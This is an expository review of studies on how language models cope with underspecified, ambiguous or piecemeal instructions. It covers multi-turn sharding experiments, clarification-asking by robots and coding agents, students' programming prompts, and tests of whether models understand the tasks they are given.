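Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete benchmark instructions into pieces they call shards. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, how fast he works, how many snowballs he wants and, last, how fast they melt. Jay would need 3 hours if none melted, but melting reduces his gain to 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs 5. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate must therefore replace its answer afterwards.

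GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. It could make several attempts, and only the best counted. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each condition. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

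| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in relative terms when the shards arrived one at a time. GPT-4.1's average fell from 76 to 49. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the shards came in one message, so the rewording caused little of the loss.

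Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less able or just more erratic. They defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Averaged over the 15 models, the 90th percentile fell from about 76 to 65, while the 10th fell from about 53 to 15. Aptitude therefore dropped by about 15%, and unreliability more than doubled.

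This separation of aptitude from unreliability is less clear for the four tasks with pass-or-fail scores. With the usual way of computing percentiles, an instruction that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 on both measures, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither measure. The results do show that many failures were not inevitable, because another run of the same conversation often succeeded.

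That differs from semantic collapse, in which repeated samples keep producing the same program. The simulated user added some of the extra variation because it could phrase and order the shards differently in each run. When Laban and colleagues lowered the user's temperature from 1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini's unreliability fell from about 50 to 32. With both the user's and the model's temperatures set to zero, unreliability was still around 30, compared with 7 or less for full instructions. A small early difference can change the model's first answer, which then becomes part of its input for later turns. The scores do not show whether failed runs shared the same misreading.

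Splitting 31 of the more complex instructions into just two parts each raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, and splitting them into eight raised it to 71. The two models designed to reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies contained more assumptions about what the user wanted.

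### Why repeating the details is not enough

A reminder should have solved the problem if the models had simply forgotten the earlier shards. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In one, the user ended the conversation by restating every shard. In the other, each user message repeated all the shards revealed so far.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
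|---|---|---|
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One at a time, earlier ones repeated in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the complete task in the final message recovered only about half of the loss. In the published version of the study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that warning the model to expect an underspecified conversation raised scores by only about 1%. They recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one instruction, then starting a new conversation with that instruction.

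A new conversation removes the model's earlier replies, which Laban and colleagues suspected were part of the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. On tasks with pass-or-fail scores, 303 of 595 failed conversations then passed, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed.

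The effect depended heavily on the task. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points when the task was to write commands to other software but lowered them by 13 points on Python functions, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. The average gain over all six tasks was only 2.7 points.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Part of this is luck, since each conversation had about six chances to improve, and a failed conversation may succeed when it is rerun. To account for this, they compared edited conversations with unedited replays in 40 cases, and replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points on average. So an early wrong answer can cause later errors even after the user has supplied the missing details, but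 deleting everything the model wrote is a crude remedy.

### Results from 2026 models

Newer models lose less, but the problem persists. Li and colleagues gave 627 instructions to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, both whole and in shards that revealed the details gradually. Every model scored lower with shards, by an average of 13.7 points for Luna, 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with full instructions but lost more than Luna with shards.

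These figures are not directly comparable with the original 39%, which is a relative loss. Unlike the original study, Li and colleagues also scored only the final answer and used temperature zero. GPT-4o appears in both studies and lost about 28 points in the first. Progress is therefore best judged by comparing Luna with GPT-4o within the newer study. Li and colleagues ran each conversation only once in their main comparison, so it cannot show whether newer models have also become more consistent.

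Laban's team has also retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Training may remove much of the remaining loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models lost at least 31% before training with its method, and that the training recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. It also lowered the smallest model's scores on complete instructions. After a little adaptation, the training helped in areas beyond the original mathematics problems, which suggests that the models had learned something general about waiting for details and combining them.

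All of these experiments give the user a definite intention and end with the complete instruction. A real user might leave out a requirement, change their mind or give up. Laban and colleagues therefore think their figures underestimate the losses in real conversations. This is plausible, but real users can also notice a wrong assumption and correct it, whereas the simulated user mostly supplied the next detail.

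### Kitchen instructions

An agent is a model that can act, for example by controlling a robot or editing files. A wrong guess by an agent may do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat, so deciding when to ask for clarification matters more. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot, each with a list of the objects in the room. In one pair, the clear instruction is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, while the ambiguous one mentions only "a mug", although the room also has a glass mug.

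An ambiguous instruction does not always justify a question. Ivanova and colleagues expect a robot to ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, but to work out that toasting bread requires a toaster. They treat safety separately, for example when the robot must choose a microwave-safe plate, because a wrong guess could do harm and asking an obvious question is more forgivable.

Three of the five methods tested use conformal prediction. The model proposes several actions and scores each one. The method uses 100 examples with known answers to set the minimum score for keeping an action, so that it keeps the intended action with a chosen probability. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the user. A good method should therefore keep more actions for an ambiguous instruction than for the clear one paired with it.

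With GPT-4, the three methods kept more actions for the ambiguous instruction in only 15% to 20% of pairs. The highest rate for any model was 44%, from Llama 3 8B with LofreeCP, a method that uses how often an action recurs in repeated samples. (According to the paper's text, only LofreeCP reached 10%, but its table lists 16% to 40% for another method, KnowNo, when a single model handles every step.) Agents mostly either never asked for help or always did.

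Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the models, especially the GPT ones, scored the top action so far above the rest that there was nothing to ask about. Similarly, in the programming results, a model settled on one reading of a vague description, so a tool that waited for disagreement asked no questions. The evidence is dated, though, since the newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. A text list of objects also leaves out clues that a real robot might see, such as a mug already under the coffee machine.

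### Software repairs with details removed

Coding agents can fill some gaps in a vague request by reading the existing code instead of guessing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents handle vague requests, using 500 reported faults from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that left out most of the detail, including code extracts and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It was given the full report, told which files needed changing, and instructed to say when it didn't have the information an agent wanted.

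The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions did not mention asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave each agent either a full report or a summary and invited questions with varying encouragement. The mild invitation told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one told them that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often the agents asked.

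| Model | Mild, summary | Mild, full report | Strong, summary | Strong, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the summaries but almost none of the full reports. Strong encouragement to ask made Llama ask about almost everything, so its questions did not indicate whether a report was complete. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when encouraged more, and nobody has explained why. How often an agent asks evidently depends as much on its instructions as on the task.

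Even Sonnet 4's result may overstate its ability to detect underspecified reports. The summaries were short and lacked code, so an agent could learn to recognise them by their appearance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real reports which people had judged to be underspecified contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault than the summaries did. A long report missing one crucial detail would be a harder test.

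To measure how much answers helped, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every model to ask questions. Each model then repaired significantly more faults than it did from the summary alone, with a relative improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked voluntarily, averaged six questions per task here, more than any other model, so its failure to ask does not come from an inability to write questions.

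Agents asked better questions when they explored the code first. The two Sonnet models usually did so, then asked roughly four questions about things they could not find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, sometimes about details that were in the code. Many of DeepSeek's questions were also too technical for the user to answer. A real user would probably know less than the simulated one, who could even name the files to change. Sonnet 3.5 asked which files to change on 9% of tasks and repaired 60% of the faults in those tasks, compared with 38% in the others. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that some of the benefit of asking questions came from help with the repair itself rather than from a clearer account of what the user wanted.

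*Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 underspecified software tasks to examine which details matter most. As agents asked more questions, the burden on the user grew, while performance often levelled off or fell. This is a reason to judge agents by what they ask as well as how often.

Other tests from 2026 don't use a simulated user. *SLR-Eval* (2026) describes one, SWE-RPG, in which an agent has to work out unstated requirements from the project's files before repairing a fault. *SLR-Eval* itself has agents look for weaknesses in the specifications of real software, and compares their findings with expert discussions that led to important changes. These discussions are better evidence of what matters in practice than details an experimenter chose to delete, though they cover only problems the experts noticed.

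### Students' programming prompts

Prompts that people write themselves avoid the artificial deletions, but the intended task is usually unknown. In one experiment, students wrote their own prompts for known tasks. The 80 students had completed a single programming course. The researchers showed them three to five examples of what a function should return and asked them to describe the function in words. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote a program from the description, and the experiment's platform tested it. Students could revise their prompt as often as they liked.

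According to *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), students eventually solved 57% of their problems on average, and one student succeeded only on the 32nd attempt.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the 1,749 prompts from this experiment. They listed the pieces of information, or clues, that describe each task and marked which ones the prompts contained. One task is to compute a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add up the results and apply the tax, but the program failed. It passed after the student added that the result should have at most two decimal places. Many other students also left out the rounding at first, although the examples showed it.

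The program passed 90% of the time when a student's final prompt for a task contained every clue, and 29% of the time when any clue was missing. Lucchetti and colleagues gave the same final prompts to newer models, with these results.

| Model | All clues present | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

Lucchetti and colleagues write that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", but this overstates how often GPT-4o failed. Some incomplete prompts succeeded because the function's name revealed what was missing, and others because they listed the answers to the test cases.

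The 90% figure probably overstates how often a complete prompt succeeds. Students could try again if a complete prompt failed, and they stopped once they passed, so successes are overrepresented among the final prompts. The researchers also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. The newer models' results did not affect when students stopped, and Llama's 50% and 57% show that a prompt with all the clues can still fail.

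Missing information mattered much more than technical vocabulary. When Lucchetti and colleagues replaced students' unusual terms with standard ones, the success rate did not reliably improve for any of three models. Replacing standard terms with unusual ones sometimes lowered it. Calling a list a "set" lowered it most, and using "print" or "display" in place of "return" also lowered it. These substitutions change the meaning of a prompt, because in Python a set is a different data type from a list, and printing a value is different from returning it.

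Rewording sometimes helped. Among the edits that led directly to a passing program, 11% were trivial rewrites and another 28% added detail to an existing clue. But when a prompt contained fewer than half the clues, changing their level of detail succeeded only about 10% of the time. Students who returned to a failure they had already seen eventually solved the task in 30% of cases, compared with 72% for students who did not. Most of their edits while they were stuck reworded the prompt without adding the missing clue.

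A few prompts contained every clue but failed because they were ambiguous. In one task, the function receives a dictionary called "planets" and should add up the masses of the entries that are planets. A student wrote "If the key is a planet", meaning the astronomical category, but the model's code checked whether the key appeared in the "planets" dictionary, which is true of every key. For these beginners, incomplete prompts were a much more common problem than ambiguous ones.

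### Clarification in chat logs

Chat logs cover a far wider range of requests. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis by Herlihy and others which found that minor and severe underspecification are about equally common in public logs. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) examined how people and models establish what the other means. The researchers used logs from WildChat, Bing Chat and MultiWOZ and trained models to label each message by its purpose. Language models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations with early misunderstandings were also more likely to break down later.

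Part of the difference may come from the kinds of conversation recorded. In MultiWOZ, people play an assistant handling requests such as hotel and train bookings, which they cannot complete without asking for dates and numbers. WildChat and Bing Chat record people using chatbots for almost anything, and many of those requests need no question. The comparison shows that models asked questions less often than people did in these logs, but not that they should have asked three times as often.

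People do not ask about every ambiguity. Ivanova and colleagues cite work by Madureira and Schlangen in which clarification made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person was following another's instructions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* compares the questions people asked in a set of dialogues with those that models ask at the same points. People hardly ever asked which object a speaker meant, even when the reference was ambiguous, but often asked when they were unsure about the task. Models asked more about references and less about the task. A model could therefore ask for clarification as often as people do and still ask about the wrong things.

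It is also hard to tell from logs whether a model's failure to ask a clarifying question did any harm. If a user asks for a function that sorts a list, receives one that sorts in ascending order and leaves, the log looks the same whether the function was right or the user gave up. Complaints and corrections are better evidence, but users make them only when they notice a mistake. The student experiment could count such mistakes because it had tests that defined what each function had to do, and ordinary chat logs have no such tests.

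## Tests of whether the model understood the task

When ten answers to a prompt agree, the model may have worked out what the prompt's author wanted, but there are four other possible explanations. Running the prompt again rarely shows which is correct, because most of them also predict agreement. Each explanation needs a different check.

| Explanation of the agreement | Observation that would support it |
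|---|---|
| The model grasped the author's intention | The answers pass the author's tests, and they change when the prompt gives signs of a different intention |
| The model followed a common default | People and other models choose the same reading, and this model switches when the prompt rules that reading out |
| The model recalled a familiar pattern | It writes nearly the same program for a task that looks similar but means something else |
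| The model made the same error each time | The error remains when the prompt states every requirement |
| The answers varied in ways the detector missed | New test inputs, more samples or a different judge split the cluster |

These explanations overlap. A reading may be a common default because the training data contains many programs that implement it, in which case the default is nearly the same as a recalled pattern. In practice, they differ in whether clear wording can override them. If a model returns the largest number for task 294 but switches to the largest integer on request, it was following a default. If the request has no effect, the model is probably repeating a pattern.

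### Comparing the answers with what the author wanted

Hidden tests are the most direct check. Richter and Papadakis call a collapse benign if every sampled program does what the author intended. They stress that nobody can tell benign from detrimental collapse without such tests.

A model may fail a test because it lacked information or because it lacked ability. To find out which, researchers can supply the full description and test it again. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, passed about twice as many MBPP tasks with the original descriptions as with the ambiguous ones, so a lack of programming ability doesn't explain the difference.

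A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have matched the author's intention by luck. Suppose two people write the same vague prompt but want different programs. A model that always writes the program the first person wants will never satisfy the second. In the weak sense of understanding, it understood the first person and misunderstood the second, although it did the same thing for both. Hidden tests therefore measure whether a model's default matches what the author wanted.

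### Changing what the instruction means

If a model acts on the meaning of an instruction, changing that meaning should change its behaviour. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this with more than 30 prompt templates for a task in which the model judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. Some templates described the task properly, for example by asking "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. Others asked an unrelated question, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about making fish stock.

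In most of the experiments, the models also received between 4 and 256 solved examples. They learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions, even in the case of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But the solved examples also reveal the task, so a person who had seen 32 pairs of sentences with their answers might also ignore an irrelevant remark about fish stock.

Without examples, the instruction is the model's only guide to the task. T0++, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and when the question was instead whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other kind, so it did not ignore its instructions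 altogether.

Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a model could understand an instruction and still fail to follow it, because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't comply. They argue that non-compliance alone can't explain their results, since a model that ignored every prompt would do equally well with all of them.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, dealt with the question of skill by giving models each question twice. One instruction was to do the task normally. The other was to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to a sum. They counted only questions that the model got right under the normal instruction, and measured how often it still gave the normal answer under the changed one:

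failure rate = Pr(normal answer under the changed instruction | correct under the normal instruction)

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and still answers 60 of those 80 correctly when told to choose a wrong answer, its failure rate is 75%. The rate excludes the other 20 questions because a model that can't answer a question correctly will often choose a wrong option by accident and appear to follow the instruction.

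The table gives the failure rates of five Qwen3.5 models, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Parameters | School reading questions | Film reviews | MultiArith sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

When the instruction changed, the smaller models nearly always carried on with the familiar task, which a user who wanted only that task would not have noticed. The largest model usually followed the changed instruction, so the early results are a poor guide to what larger models do now.

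Some of the middle failure rates are hard to interpret. Choosing at random gives a failure rate of 25% with four options and 50% with two sentiments, so the 9-billion-parameter model's results on the reading questions and film reviews could reflect confusion as much as partial obedience. On sentences from financial news, its failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, which is possible only if the model nearly always followed one wording and mostly ignored another.

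Two features of the experiment may have raised the failure rates. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' written reasoning, so for the reading questions and reviews a model had to find the right answer and avoid it while producing a single token. A small model might understand the instruction but be unable to do both at once. The prompts for the sums also ended with a request to return "only the final answer", which could mean the answer to the sum instead of its double. That might help explain why the largest model, which solved 97% of the MultiArith sums, did no better than a smaller one at doubling them.

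### Familiar programs with one thing changed

The same approach can test whether a model is recalling a program. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 change one element of the logic in each reference solution from MBPP+ and from BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks. GPT-5 then edited each task description to match, changing the wording as little as possible. Four programmers reviewed every pair and judged 91% of the modified MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the modified BigCodeBench tasks to be about as difficult as the originals.

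As a control, GPT-5 also reworded the original descriptions without changing the task. The table shows the average relative fall in pass rates across the models.

| Change to the description | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | 0% | 5% |
| Similar wording, different task | 12% | 46% |

Changing a prompt's meaning lowered performance far more than changing its wording. Larger models were less affected on the simple tasks, where Llama 3.1 70B lost no performance, but that model's pass rate fell by 37% on BigCodeBench.

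The drop alone does not show that the models were repeating old solutions. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by the similarity between the new programs and the original reference solutions, and call the product the Harmful Memorization Index. Similarity is an awkward measure here because only one element of each solution changed, so a correct new program should closely resemble the old one. On BigCodeBench, Llama 3.1 70B's programs had an average similarity to the original solutions of only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, which hardly suggests copying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot show whether a solution was in the training data, or rule out a more general failure to adapt. Running each failed program on the original task's tests would check more directly whether the model had solved the old task.

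The training experiments give some support to the idea that the model recalls patterns. Training Llama 3.1 8B on solved BigCodeBench tasks raised its pass rate on other tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but also raised the index from 0.07 to 0.18. Training that rewarded working code, regardless of its form, produced a pass rate of 26.8% and an index of 0.08. Learning to imitate solutions seems to have made the model slightly better at the benchmark but considerably worse at detecting changes to a task.

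*Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes a case where recall is easier to recognise. In a classic puzzle, the solver is given some facts about the animals on a farm and must work out how many there are of each kind. In the altered version, the solver must say how many kinds of animal there are. A model that starts solving equations is answering the classic puzzle instead of the altered one.

### Defining a concept and then using it

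Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether a correct definition is as good evidence of understanding when it comes from a model as when it comes from a person. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

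Their argument starts from how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, all in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Let f\*(x) be 1 if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not, and let f(x) be how a particular person or model judges it. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person whose f matches f\* on those questions also matches it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f\* on the keystone but not everywhere. (The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were elaborate false fronts.)

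Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time to edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. They were wrong about 27% of the time when deciding whether an example fit the concept. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figure so that guessing would score 1.

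These rates are high, but the conclusion assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study did not give the same tests to a human group. In response to the concern that their tasks were too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, experts judged 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model's "error" there could be a reasonable disagreement with the experts.

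They also considered whether a definition alone is too small a keystone. In a simulation, they required several correct judgements about examples as well as a definition, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions correctly. The stricter requirement helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would do so only 35% of the time.

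*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more broadly to this style of argument. It argues that when models fail particular tasks that people pass, this does not show that they lack the underlying ability altogether, because understanding may come in degrees and models learn very differently from people. This objection fairly limits what can be concluded from calling a failure a "potemkin". The practical finding still holds, because a good definition from one of these models did not reliably mean that the model would use the concept well.

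For an underspecified prompt, the test can show that a model doesn't understand a term in the description, such as "heterogeneous list", but not whether the model chose the intended reading. Someone can understand every word of an unclear request and still have to guess what it means.

### Mistakes that a model repeats when it checks itself

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. Contradictions like GPT-4o's are evidence against the model holding one stable misconception.

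A model can avoid contradicting itself and still have a concept wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured how often each model's judgement of its own output agreed with what it had set out to produce, across 491 concepts, and compared this with how often the model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as errors. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam.

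This pattern would make sense if some models have firm misconceptions that they apply both when writing and when checking, but the evidence for that is limited. With ten models, a few unusual ones could produce the association. It also disappeared within individual models: a model was no more error-prone on the concepts it applied most consistently. And it weakened a lot when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of their twelve tests, the one on correct answers with incomplete reasoning. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as an independent check.

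Self-consistency scores also depend on the test. GPT-4o had the worst score of nine models in the earlier study, but its answers were almost perfectly consistent on several of the later tests, which used different concepts and prompts.

Models can also fill in missing information without flagging the omission. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged definitions that the researchers had deliberately made false, often by removing an essential part. One definition omitted the condition that a computer loads pages of memory only when a program refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied this condition in its reasoning and rated the incomplete definition as correct. Its reasoning clearly showed knowledge of the concept, and that knowledge seems to have kept it from detecting the omission. A model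 may similarly complete a vague prompt with the usual details and write ten matching programs. The researchers add that people would probably miss some of these omissions too.

### Asking the model to list the readings

Understanding in the strong sense requires a model to recognize the other readings, and the simplest way to check is to ask the model. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* They used DUST, a collection of 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each paired with a clearer version. They put each pair into a statement that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specific, then swapped the labels and checked which statement the model assigned a higher probability.

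Mistral 7B preferred the correct labels 74% of the time and Llama 2 7B 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a control experiment with obviously positive and negative sentences, the models averaged only 75%, so the method probably misses some of what models can recognise.

Wildenburg and colleagues then tested the models without mentioning underspecification. The sentence "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag" does not make clear who had the bag. A model that registers both readings should find the continuations "Andrei had a yellow bag" and "Danny had a yellow bag" about equally likely, and should strongly prefer one of them after a clearer sentence. The models' preferences were no weaker after the unclear sentences. They may have settled on a default reading, but they also often preferred the wrong continuation after a clear sentence, so the test can't show whether they chose one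 reading or just had difficulty with the sentences.

Mitsui's results with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that newer models are much better at listing alternatives. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that larger models tend to produce more of the valid readings of an ambiguous question than smaller ones do.

The main danger of asking a model to look for ambiguities is that it will usually find some, whether or not they matter. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool that looks for unclear phrases in the specification of a data analysis before writing any code. For each phrase, the model explains why it matters, asks the user a question and offers two interpretations. In one experiment, six models examined the same specification ten times each. They could report up to three problems per run, and they reported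 172 out of a possible 180. The specification may have had three problems, but the models may equally have reported three because that was the limit. A fair test would include clear specifications and count false alarms.

Someone also has to decide which readings are plausible. *Trick or Neat* (2025), which tests whether models recognise ambiguous sentences, gives the example "The man saw the woman with the dress." Grammatically, this could mean that the man used the dress to see her, but nobody would read it that way. A model that lists this reading has analysed the grammar correctly, but asking users whether they meant it would annoy them.

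*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained a model to give several interpretations of a question, with an answer to each. Three annotators then judged 172 of these pairs, but only on whether the interpretation explained its answer. This helps a reader choose among the answers, because a wrong answer is easier to reject when its interpretation is stated. However, even a sensible list of interpretations may omit the one the user intended, and the annotators' judgments do not measure how often the list included it.

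### Task 294 under all four tests

The results below are invented to show how the tests work together. Three models have each written ten programs for task 294, and each model's programs agree with one another. The experimenter runs them on the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, and then tries the other tests.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's tests, which require the largest integer | Fails (returns 7.5) | Fails (returns 7.5) | Passes (returns 5) |
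| Instruction changed to "find the largest integer" | Returns 5 | Returns 7.5 | Returns 5 |
| Instruction changed to "find the largest number, including decimals" | Returns 7.5 | Returns 7.5 | Returns 5 |
| Define "heterogeneous list" and write one | Correct definition and example | Correct definition, but the example contains only integers | Correct definition and example |
| List the readings of the original description | Largest number, largest integer, last text | Largest number | Largest integer |

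Model A defaulted to one reading of the description. It can identify the intended reading and write the intended program, so its only fault was choosing a reading without flagging the choice. One more word in the description would have been enough to get the intended program.

Model B looks the same as Model A on the author's tests but has a more serious problem. It writes the same program whatever the instruction says, which suggests that it is recalling a pattern, and its example suggests that it doesn't fully understand the term "heterogeneous" either. The experimenter should also check whether Model B can write code that picks out integers at all, since a lack of skill would produce the same result.

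Only Model C passes the author's tests, but it passes by coincidence and does not follow the request to include decimals. Anyone who looked only at the first row would choose Model C, although only Model A does what the user asks.

Two further checks would be worthwhile. Asking Model A to list the readings of "find the largest integer" would show whether it invents alternatives even when the instruction is clear. Running all the programs on a list that contains only words might show that some return nothing and others crash. That would be a real difference in behaviour that the original test inputs did not expose, though it would be unrelated to decimals and integers.

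### Whether missing an unstated intention is a misunderstanding

Some people will object that a model can't misunderstand something the prompt never specified. Claude didn't misread any words in task 294, but the task's author never said that only integers count. On this view, the tests measure how well a model guesses, and the person who wrote the prompt is responsible for the failure.

The usual reply is that a competent reader would notice the gap and either ask about it or state an assumption. A programmer who returns the largest number and adds the comment "compares integers and decimals, ignores text" has also guessed, but the prompt's author can see the guess and correct it. Richter and Papadakis similarly complain that the model "silently commits" to a reading. They accept that human developers sometimes commit to one interpretation too, so their objection can only be that the model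 doesn't state which reading it chose.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the model's knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* uses a question about *The Jungle Book*, which has more than one film version. A model with knowledge of two of the films can recognise that the question has two answers. If it has knowledge of only one, its confident answer comes from that gap rather than from a careless reading of the question. *What Is a Clarification?* therefore treats ambiguity as depending on the model as well as the text. This helps explain a model's behaviour, but it would be a strange standard for judging it, because the less knowledge a model had, the fewer questions would count as ambiguous for it.

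Evidence about people complicates the reply further. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* examined 100 dialogues in which one player of the game Minecraft told another what to build. The builders asked for clarification in 77% of the dialogues, but only one of the 24 ambiguous references to something said earlier was close to the subject of a later question. When one builder heard the phrase "the previous one", they guessed, placed the blocks wrongly, fixed them and asked "like that?" At the same point, a language model asked which of two places was meant.

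It made sense for the builders to guess, because their partner was watching and would notice a mistake at once, and a misplaced block took seconds to move. A question or a stated assumption is much more useful to someone who receives a function and uses it for months without testing it on decimals.

A model that chooses a reasonable but unintended reading of a prompt has not misread the text. It is still at fault if it can list the other readings when asked but mentions none of them when a wrong guess would be hard to notice. Hidden tests can't detect this fault because they run the code and ignore the comments and the explanation around it, so a model that states its assumption gets the same score as one that leaves it unstated.

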